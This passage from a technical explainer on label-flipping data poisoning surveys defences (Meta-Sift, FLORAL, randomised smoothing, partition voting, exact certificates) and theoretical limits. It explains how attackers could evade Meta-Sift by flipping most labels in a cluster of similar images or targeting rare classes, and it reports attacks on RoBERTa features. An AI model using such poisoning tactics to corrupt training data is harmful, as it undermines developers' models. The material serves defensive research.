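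A larger sample is more likely to include flips. On the traffic signs, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images, or 10% of the dataset, when the attacker relabelled one class as another. That is too few to train a good model on directly, but they can replace the trusted sample in another defence. On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, Meta-Weight-Net did about as well with images chosen by Meta-Sift as with a genuinely clean sample.

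Meta-Sift does not identify which of the remaining examples have flipped labels. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that to find them with Meta-Sift, a defender has to know the share of poisoned examples or guess a threshold.

### When Meta-Sift's assumptions fail

The first assumption is that most of the data are clean. A model trained only on clean examples or only on flipped ones does badly on the other kind, so a high loss shows that the two conflict but not which is correctly labelled. About 18% of the images Meta-Sift chose as dogs had flipped labels when half of the "dog" labels were false, and about 12% of all its choices did when half of all labels were randomly flipped.

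Such attacks can require control of only a small part of a dataset, because clean examples have to be the majority within each class, and a rare class can be small. Dahme's traffic recordings included about 182 trucks in the training set, so relabelling 183 cars as trucks, about 2% of the roughly 9,600 recordings, would make most of the "truck" labels false. Zeng and colleagues consider such attacks impractical on the grounds that an attacker would have to control half of a very large dataset.

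Meta-Sift also assumes that flipped labels have a high loss. An attacker can give them a low loss by flipping most of the labels in a group of similar images. Suppose the attacker relabels 80 of 100 images of dark cats as "dog", and a model trained on the whole dataset gives each of these 100 images an 80% probability of being a dog. The flipped labels then have a loss of 0.22, while the 20 correct labels have a loss of 1.61.

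Solving the bilevel problem exactly could still expose these flips. If B left out all 80 at once, the model could learn from the other cats that dark cats are cats, and the loss on each flip might rise to 3. But Meta-Sift starts with a model trained on everything and computes each weight from the loss alone, so it would probably rank the flips above the correctly labelled dark cats.

A small sample might still stay clean, because ordinary dogs with a loss of 0.05 would rank above the flips. However, the sample would also be missing the correctly labelled dark cats. A bilevel filter that relied on it would have little evidence about dark cats, the group the attacker had chosen.

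The loss can also be high across a split when no label is false. If B contains no sevens with a crossbar, a model trained on B may misread all of them. Solving the exact problem could then exclude unusual but correctly labelled examples instead of the flipped ones.

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift against attackers who knew about it and disguised poisoned images with small pixel changes. All 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected were still clean. The researchers did not test an attacker who chose which labels to flip in order to evade Meta-Sift, so its perfect results on pure flips cover only random flips and flips from one class to another.

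### Later ways of building a trusted sample

*Q-Detection* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) keeps Meta-Sift's split but trains the weight network by solving a problem suited to quantum computers. The filtering experiments ran mainly on simulators and used only the traffic-sign dataset. At flip rates from 3% to 30%, Q-Detection and Meta-Sift each chose 4,000 images with no flipped labels. The flips were evidently easy to avoid, since a loss scan that discarded high-loss images also chose none at rates up to 10%, and at 20% and 30% it chose only 6% to 7% as many as random choice would.

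The claimed speed-up of more than 20% is an estimate. In simulation, training took 69 minutes, of which 66.9 were spent simulating the quantum device. He and colleagues assume that real hardware would do this part 1,000 times faster. That would reduce the total to 2.17 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for Meta-Sift. The estimate doesn't include time for communicating with the device, which the procedure calls 3,568 times.

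*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds a trusted set in stages. The method first picks a few credible examples from each class, then trains a model to forget them while learning the rest. Examples whose loss becomes high probably resemble the trusted ones, so they join the set. The tests used backdoor attacks, not attacks that only flip labels.

### FLORAL trains on flipped labels

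*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, a method that neither deletes examples nor needs a trusted sample during training. FLORAL deliberately flips some labels while training an SVM, so that the boundary does not depend too much on any small group of labels. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model during training to make it more robust.

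FLORAL uses an equivalent form of the SVM problem in which every training example has a multiplier λᵢ between 0 and C. The model predicts the sign of

Σ λᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b,

where k is the kernel. Examples with a multiplier above zero are called support vectors, and the others have no effect on the boundary. Training chooses the multipliers to minimise

½ Σᵢⱼ λᵢ λⱼ yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σ λᵢ, subject to Σ λᵢ yᵢ = 0.

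In FLORAL's bilevel problem, the outer part is this minimisation with some labels flipped. The inner part is a simulated attacker who flips the k labels with the largest multipliers. Each round works as follows:

1. Rank the examples by their current multipliers and take the top 2k.
2. Choose k of these at random and flip their labels.
3. Take one training step with these labels. The step raises an example's multiplier if its label times its score, without b, is below 1, and lowers it if the product is above 1.
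4. Adjust the multipliers to meet the constraints, restore the original labels, and start the next round.

This can also undo a real attack. In a fully trained SVM, every example on the wrong side of the boundary has the maximum multiplier, C. False labels that the model does not fit are therefore at the top of the ranking, and FLORAL's simulated attacker may flip them back. On Moon, a synthetic dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, FLORAL restored 25% to 35% of the false labels. That figure does not count the correct labels it also flipped.

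### Why the inner attacker does not maximise the loss

A more obvious design would train the model to minimise its loss under the flips that maximise that loss. Bal and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting this minimax form:

- The hinge loss is only an upper bound on the number of errors, so flips that maximise it may not cause the most errors.
- The attacker would choose the examples furthest from the boundary. Bal and colleagues argue that such flips are easy to notice, and that flipping support vectors does more damage.
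- Searching for the most harmful combination of flips would take too long.

The second reason conflicts with earlier evidence. When Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared simple attacks on SVMs, flipping the labels furthest from the boundary did far more harm than flipping the nearest ones. A better argument for FLORAL's ranking may be that it places false labels near the top when the model fits them badly.

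### What the stability theorem covers

Bal and colleagues also prove that if FLORAL's training starts close enough to an equilibrium and takes small enough steps, it stays close and converges to that equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of multipliers that a training step leaves unchanged after the simulated attacker has flipped the top k labels. The theorem does not establish that the resulting model is accurate, or how many real flips it can withstand. Convergence from any starting point requires a further condition, which limits how much label changes can affect the multipliers.

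The proof also assumes that no multipliers are tied, which makes the top k unambiguous. But many examples can have a multiplier of exactly C, especially when there are many false labels. In the proof, the attacker always flips the top k, while the algorithm picks k of the top 2k at random, so the labels can keep changing near an equilibrium.

Another problem is that the proof needs a constant to be below 1, which Bal and colleagues say small steps ensure. With an RBF kernel, however, each example's similarities to all the others must also add up to less than 1, which is unlikely for Moon's 500 training points in a plane. The local result can probably be proved another way, because FLORAL is training an ordinary SVM as long as the flipped labels stay the same.

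### Accuracy under attack

The next table shows accuracy on Moon at the end of training. The attacker flipped the labels of the examples furthest from a linear classifier's boundary. "Relabelling" is the nearest-neighbour defence of Paudice and colleagues, and Curie is a filter that clusters the data and then deletes suspicious examples.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | Neural network | Relabelling | Curie |
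|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.0% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| 5% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 92.6% | 88.1% | 90.3% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 85.5% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 91.7% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 86.5% | 77.1% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 76.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 64.7% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

FLORAL's advantage over the plain SVM was largest at flip rates of 15% and 20%, where it exceeded nine points. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, because Bal and colleagues tried several values of k and reported the best. Larger values worked better when more labels were false, but a defender without correct labels to test on would have to guess k. Bal and colleagues also helped the other defences by setting their parameters to match the true flip rate.

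FLORAL did less well against some other attacks on Moon. When ALFA flipped 10% of the labels, FLORAL's accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 89.3% for the plain SVM and 95.4% for relabelling. At 25%, FLORAL had the highest accuracy at 76.3%, compared with 75.0% for the plain SVM. When the greedy attack flipped 25%, FLORAL and relabelling both reached about 90%, and the plain SVM reached 82.2%.

Bal and colleagues also tested FLORAL on IMDB film reviews, using RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They also extracted its features for 20,000 training reviews and trained SVMs on those features, with and without FLORAL.

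| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain SVM | RoBERTa | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| 35% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 76.7% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% | 70.6% |

With 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL was about nine points more accurate than RoBERTa but only half a point more accurate than a plain SVM on RoBERTa's features, so nearly all of the improvement came from using an SVM on those features, not from adversarial training.

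Even the comparison between the SVM and RoBERTa may be uneven. The attacker chose the reviews that most influenced a copy of RoBERTa trained on clean labels, so the flips may have been especially harmful to RoBERTa. It is also unclear from the paper whether the SVMs' features came from a model fine-tuned on clean labels. If they did, the features carried information from correct labels that a real defender would not have.

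### The cost on clean data

On clean data, FLORAL was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than a plain SVM on Moon and equally accurate on the film reviews. The loss grows with k, so a defender who prepared for a large attack that never came would probably lose more accuracy.

The harm a filter does depends on which correct labels it deletes or changes. Curie lost 2.7 points on clean Moon data. Relabelling lost 8.7 points in the table but none with two other kernel settings. Meta-Sift deletes nothing itself, so any loss comes from the defence that uses its sample, such as Meta-Weight-Net.

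Either approach could work poorly on rare classes. Filters often discard rare examples because models fit them badly. FLORAL keeps them but may flip their labels more often than others. The constraint Σ λᵢ yᵢ = 0 makes the multipliers of each class sum to the same total. If one class has 5 examples and the other has 95, the average multiplier in the rare class is 19 times as large, so FLORAL's simulated attacker would tend to flip those five labels first. All of Bal and colleagues' datasets had two classes of similar size, so their results do not measure this effect.

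## What can be proved about surviving label flips

Testing a defence shows how it does against the attacks someone has tried. A certificate covers all the others too. It is a proof that no choice of up to r label flips in the training data would change the model's prediction for a given input. The largest r that the proof supports is the prediction's certified radius. (The lower bound on preference flips described earlier is narrower, since it covers only attacks with one particular target.)

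A defender can compute a certificate from data that an attacker may already have altered. If a prediction has a radius of 100 and the attacker flipped at most 100 labels, the true labels lie within that radius, so a model trained on them would make the same prediction. That prediction can still be wrong, because a model can make mistakes even when trained on clean data. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r flips, the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. This measure is conservative because it allows a different set of flips for each test example, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

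### Randomised smoothing over labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, presented the first certificates of this kind for poisoned training data. Their defence adds random flips on purpose. In principle, it works as follows:

1. Flip every training label independently with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the result and record its prediction for the input.
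3. Do this for all possible random flips, and choose the class with the largest share of the predictions, weighted by how likely each set of flips is.

The noise partly hides the attacker's changes. If q is 40%, an untouched label has a 60% chance of keeping its true value, and one that the attacker has flipped still has a 40% chance of returning to it. A few malicious flips therefore change the shares only slightly, and a class with a large majority keeps it. With two classes and a majority share of p, the prediction survives any attack of up to

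r = log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))]

flips, rounded down. If p is 99%, this gives 19 flips when q is 40% and none when q is 10%. But more noise also makes the training labels worse, which tends to shrink the majority.

Certifying a large radius requires an extreme majority. With q at 12%, the formula certifies 175 flips only if the minority share is below 10⁻²³⁰, which nobody could establish by training sample classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using least squares on fixed features, which come from a network trained without the suspect labels. The output is then a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs, so they can calculate a bound on the effect of the noise.

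On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified correct predictions for half of the test images against 175 flips among the 50,000 training labels. On a dataset of dogs and fish with 1,800 training images, certified accuracy was 81.3% at 23 flips. Without smoothing, an attacker could change the prediction for over 99% of the test images with at most 23 flips each. Smoothing lowers accuracy on clean data. In telling ones from sevens, accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

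### Partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certified more flips by making sure that each label reaches only one voter:

1. Sort the training examples by their inputs, ignoring the labels, and deal them out into k groups.
2. Train one classifier on each group's labels.
3. Let every classifier vote on a new input. The class with the most votes wins, and a fixed rule breaks ties.

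A flip cannot move an example to another group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 620 of 1,000 votes go to the winning class, 300 to the runner-up and 80 to other classes. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead of 320 by two. After 160 such flips, both classes have 460 votes. The certified radius is therefore (620 − 300)/2 = 160 if the winner also wins ties, and 159 if the runner-up does.

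With 1,000 groups, each voter for CIFAR-10 learns from just 50 labels. The voters can still be fairly accurate because they share features learned from all the training images without using their labels. In the table, the median radius is the number of flips at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Voters | Median certified radius | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one voter |
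|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| 250 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

The radius cannot exceed half the number of voters, so 50 voters can certify at most 25 flips. Using 1,000 voters raises the median radius to 392 flips, or 0.8% of the labels, and lowers accuracy by about two points. That is still small by the standards of published attacks; FLIP, the label-only backdoor, used 500 to 1,500 flips in its most successful tests on the same dataset.

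Most of this protection depends on the inputs being genuine. Levine and Feizi also designed a version for attackers who can insert or remove images, and its voters cannot share features. With 50 voters, it had a median radius of nine insertions or deletions and a clean accuracy of 70.2%.

### Counting the flips each voter needs

Partition voting assumes that a single flip is enough to change any voter's vote. This is pessimistic when there are few voters. Ten voters could certify at most five flips on CIFAR-10, even though each would have learned from 5,000 labels and it might take many flips to change its vote.

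Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one flip is enough to turn a voter. Their method, EnsembleCert, uses the number of flips needed to turn each voter to each class to find the fewest flips that could overturn the result. In the example with 1,000 voters, suppose that turning any voter takes three flips and the winner wins ties. The attacker has to turn 161 voters, which takes 483 flips, so the certified radius rises from 160 to 482.

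In practice, some voters' votes take fewer label flips to change than others. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, while moving it from the winner to a third class, or from a third class to the runner-up, reduces it by one. Finding the combination of moves that changes the result with the fewest flips is a form of the knapsack problem, and EnsembleCert solves it in time that grows with the square of the number of voters.

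The harder part is finding how many flips would change each voter's vote, because this is the attacker's bilevel problem again. A second method, ScaLabelCert, makes it solvable by treating each voter as an infinitely wide neural network.

### Wide networks as kernel methods

The wider a network is, the less each parameter has to move during training. At infinite width, the network's internal features don't change, and training only determines how much each training example contributes to a prediction, as in a kernel method such as an SVM. The matching kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, treats two inputs as similar if they would push the network's parameters in similar directions. An infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as an SVM with this kernel if it is trained with the hinge loss, or as kernel regression if it is trained with a squared loss.

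*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) uses this link in LabelCert, the first exact certificate for neural networks against a poisoning attack. An exact certificate gives the true radius, while smoothing and partition voting give only a lower bound. SVM training is a convex problem, so its solutions are exactly those that satisfy a known set of conditions. LabelCert adds these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints, which turns two nested optimisations into one. Further rewriting turns this into a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard type of problem in which some variables, such as whether to flip a label, must be whole numbers.

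Solving such a programme can take exponential time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe LabelCert as practical for up to a few hundred training examples, while *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) puts the limit at 20 to 40 labels. Such small numbers can be enough for graph networks, which use a few labels to classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that flipping a single label in one small social network could reduce a graph network's accuracy by 50%.

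ScaLabelCert avoids the programme by choosing a very small value for C, the constant that limits each training example's influence on an SVM. Below a certain value of C, every example has the maximum influence whatever the labels are. The prediction for an input x is then the sign of

Σ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

a vote of all the training labels weighted by similarity to x. The best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. Suppose the contributions are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which add up to 0.8. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 0.2, and flipping the second lowers it to −0.4. It takes two flips to change the prediction, so the certified radius is exactly 1. Kernel regression also gives a weighted sum of the labels, so the same calculation works there with different weights.

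### Ten voters against a thousand

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested EnsembleCert on CIFAR-10 with kernel regression and strong regularisation, a penalty that limits the influence of any one label. The median certified radius was 219 flips with 10 voters and 173 with 1,000, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim of certifying up to 26.5% more flips with a hundredth of the voters. On handwritten digits, the median was 356 flips with 12 voters and 82 with 1,200.

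The advantage of few voters depends on the regularisation. When it was weak, the median radius on CIFAR-10 grew almost in proportion to the number of voters, because a few flips really could change a voter's prediction. The 219 flips are also well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi certified with 1,000 voters of a different kind. The real gap is probably wider, because Mohgaonkar and colleagues take the median over correctly classified images only, while Levine and Feizi count all test images. The experiment therefore shows that splitting the data can waste the robustness of a strongly regularised model, but not that ten voters beat the best ensemble of a thousand.

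A single SVM trained on all of CIFAR-10 kept some certified accuracy at up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles could certify nothing beyond 500. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the clean accuracy of SVMs with a small C as competitive, but a small C does sacrifice some accuracy for robustness.

These proofs are exact only for infinitely wide networks. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output differs from the SVM's by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. As w rises from 100 to 10,000, ln(w)/√w falls from 0.46 to 0.09. Without the constant, though, a developer cannot tell how wide the network needs to be.

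Ordinary deep networks also learn their features from the labels, and the infinite-width limit rules this out. Dey and Islam's tests of filters showed how badly false labels can distort such features. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the inputs were features learned without labels, and the wide network had one hidden layer with no non-linear step. The network could draw only flat boundaries in the space of those features, so the certificates cover a model much closer to a linear classifier than to a deep network trained from scratch.

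### A limit on every defence

No defence can guarantee a low error if two different sets of true labels could have led to the same flipped data. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 vehicles in a training set are pickups, and the learner has no prior information about whether pickups count as trucks or cars. If they are trucks, the attacker relabels a random 50 of them as cars. If they are cars, the attacker relabels a random 50 as trucks. Either way, the learner receives a random half of the pickups labelled "truck", the other half labelled "car", and the same labels on everything else.

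The learner cannot tell the two cases apart, so it produces the same classifier in both. Any label that classifier gives a pickup is wrong in one of the two cases. If pickups also make up 10% of new vehicles, the error rates in the two cases add up to at least 10%, so an attacker who flips 5% of the labels causes an error rate of at least 5% in at least one case.

If two possible true labelling rules disagree on a share 2ε of inputs, an attacker can flip half the labels there, a share ε of all labels. Every learner then has an error of at least ε under one of the two rules, or an average error of at least ε if it makes random choices. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power helps. Similar reasoning gives the limit of one half on the breakdown point in regression.

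The same limit applies to certificates. Suppose a learner would classify pickups correctly after training on clean labels, whichever truth holds. The two clean datasets differ in 100 labels, so for any given pickup, the certified radii under the two truths must add up to less than 100. Otherwise, some dataset in between would have to produce both predictions. This makes rare classes the hardest to certify. Dahme's traffic recordings contain 182 trucks, so a learner with the same certified radius whether those vehicles are labelled trucks or cars could not certify a truck against 91 flips.

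The argument requires that both truths are possible and that the learner sees only inputs and labels, so extra information can get round it:

- **Trusted labels.** A few correctly labelled pickups would settle the question.
- **Records of who labelled what.** If one contractor supplied all 50 of the "car" labels and many others supplied the "truck" labels, the defender has a reason to prefer "truck".
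- **Limits on the attacker.** If the flips are random across the whole dataset and affect fewer than half of the labels, the majority label among enough pickups is almost certainly correct.
- **Knowledge about the truth.** The defender may be able to rule out one of the two truths, or all pairs of truths that differ on only a few inputs.

A specialised version of partition voting distinguished handwritten ones from sevens with a clean accuracy of 95.5%, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. The features learned without labels presumably already separated the two digits, so the labels were needed only to identify which group was which. The two ways of matching digits to groups disagree on every image, so an attacker would have to flip about half the labels to make them indistinguishable.

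### What a learner can compute

Even when the data contain enough information, finding a good classifier may take too long. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for linear classifiers, also called halfspaces. In the standard model of adversarial label noise, the attacker may falsify a share η of the labels but cannot change the distribution of the inputs.

With no restriction on the inputs, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on noisy data is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) notes that using another kind of classifier to match the best linear one is as hard as learning a broad class of logical formulas called DNF, a problem that had long been open.

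Assumptions about the inputs make efficient learning possible. In *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) assume that the true boundary passes through the centre of the inputs, which follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has a single peak, as a bell curve does, and is centred on zero with the same variance in every direction. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, has an error of at most ε as long as η is below a constant times ε. The two-truths argument shows that no algorithm could improve on this error bound by more than a constant factor.

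Simply minimising the hinge loss tolerates far less noise, because false labels far from the boundary have an enormous loss. The furthest-first attack on SVMs exploits the same weakness. Awasthi and colleagues avoid it by working near the boundary:

1. Start with a rough classifier and keep only the examples in a band around its boundary.
2. Among classifiers close to the current one, find one with a low hinge loss on those examples, scaled to the width of the band.
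3. Narrow the band and repeat. Each round reduces the error by a constant factor.

The classifiers still under consideration almost all agree outside the band, so the algorithm can ignore flips there. No example inside the band is far enough from the boundary to dominate the loss. For an error of ε with d features, minimising the ordinary hinge loss tolerates a noise rate proportional to ε²/√d, while the new algorithm tolerates a rate proportional to ε. With ε = 10% and d = 100, these rates are 0.1% and 10%, each times an unspecified constant.

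The assumption about the inputs is strong. Features from an image network often form a separate cluster for each class, and a log-concave distribution cannot have separate clusters. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) instead addresses inputs in which every feature has two possible values.

### Hardness results after October 2026

Some proofs that robust learning is slow relied on the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true.

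At least two results on linear classifiers are affected:

- Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, studied data in which a gap of width γ separates most examples from the boundary. Their algorithm finds a linear classifier with an error close to the best possible, in time that grows roughly as 2 to the power 1/γ². That algorithm still works. Their proof that no algorithm can do much better assumed ETH.
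- *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) considers classifiers that must also withstand small changes to test inputs. Its lower bound on running time assumed Gap-ETH, which says that even approximating 3-SAT takes exponential time. A fast exact algorithm also solves the approximate problem, so this assumption has fallen too.

Diakonikolas and Kane's bound may still be provable from a weaker hypothesis that the new 3-SAT algorithm does not contradict. The algorithm makes the exponent in its running time grow only slightly more slowly than the number of variables, and their bound already allows for small reductions of that kind.

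The NP-hardness results still hold because they never depended on ETH. Other results assume that certain problems from cryptography are hard. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) shows that learning can be hard even when the inputs follow a bell curve, if a problem called Learning With Errors is hard enough. This is consistent with the work of Awasthi and colleagues, whose algorithm only brings the error within a constant factor of the noise rate, so the hardness must apply to learners that aim closer to the best possible error. The new algorithm does not by itself break the cryptographic assumption, because it speeds up 3-SAT and its close relatives, not NP problems in general.
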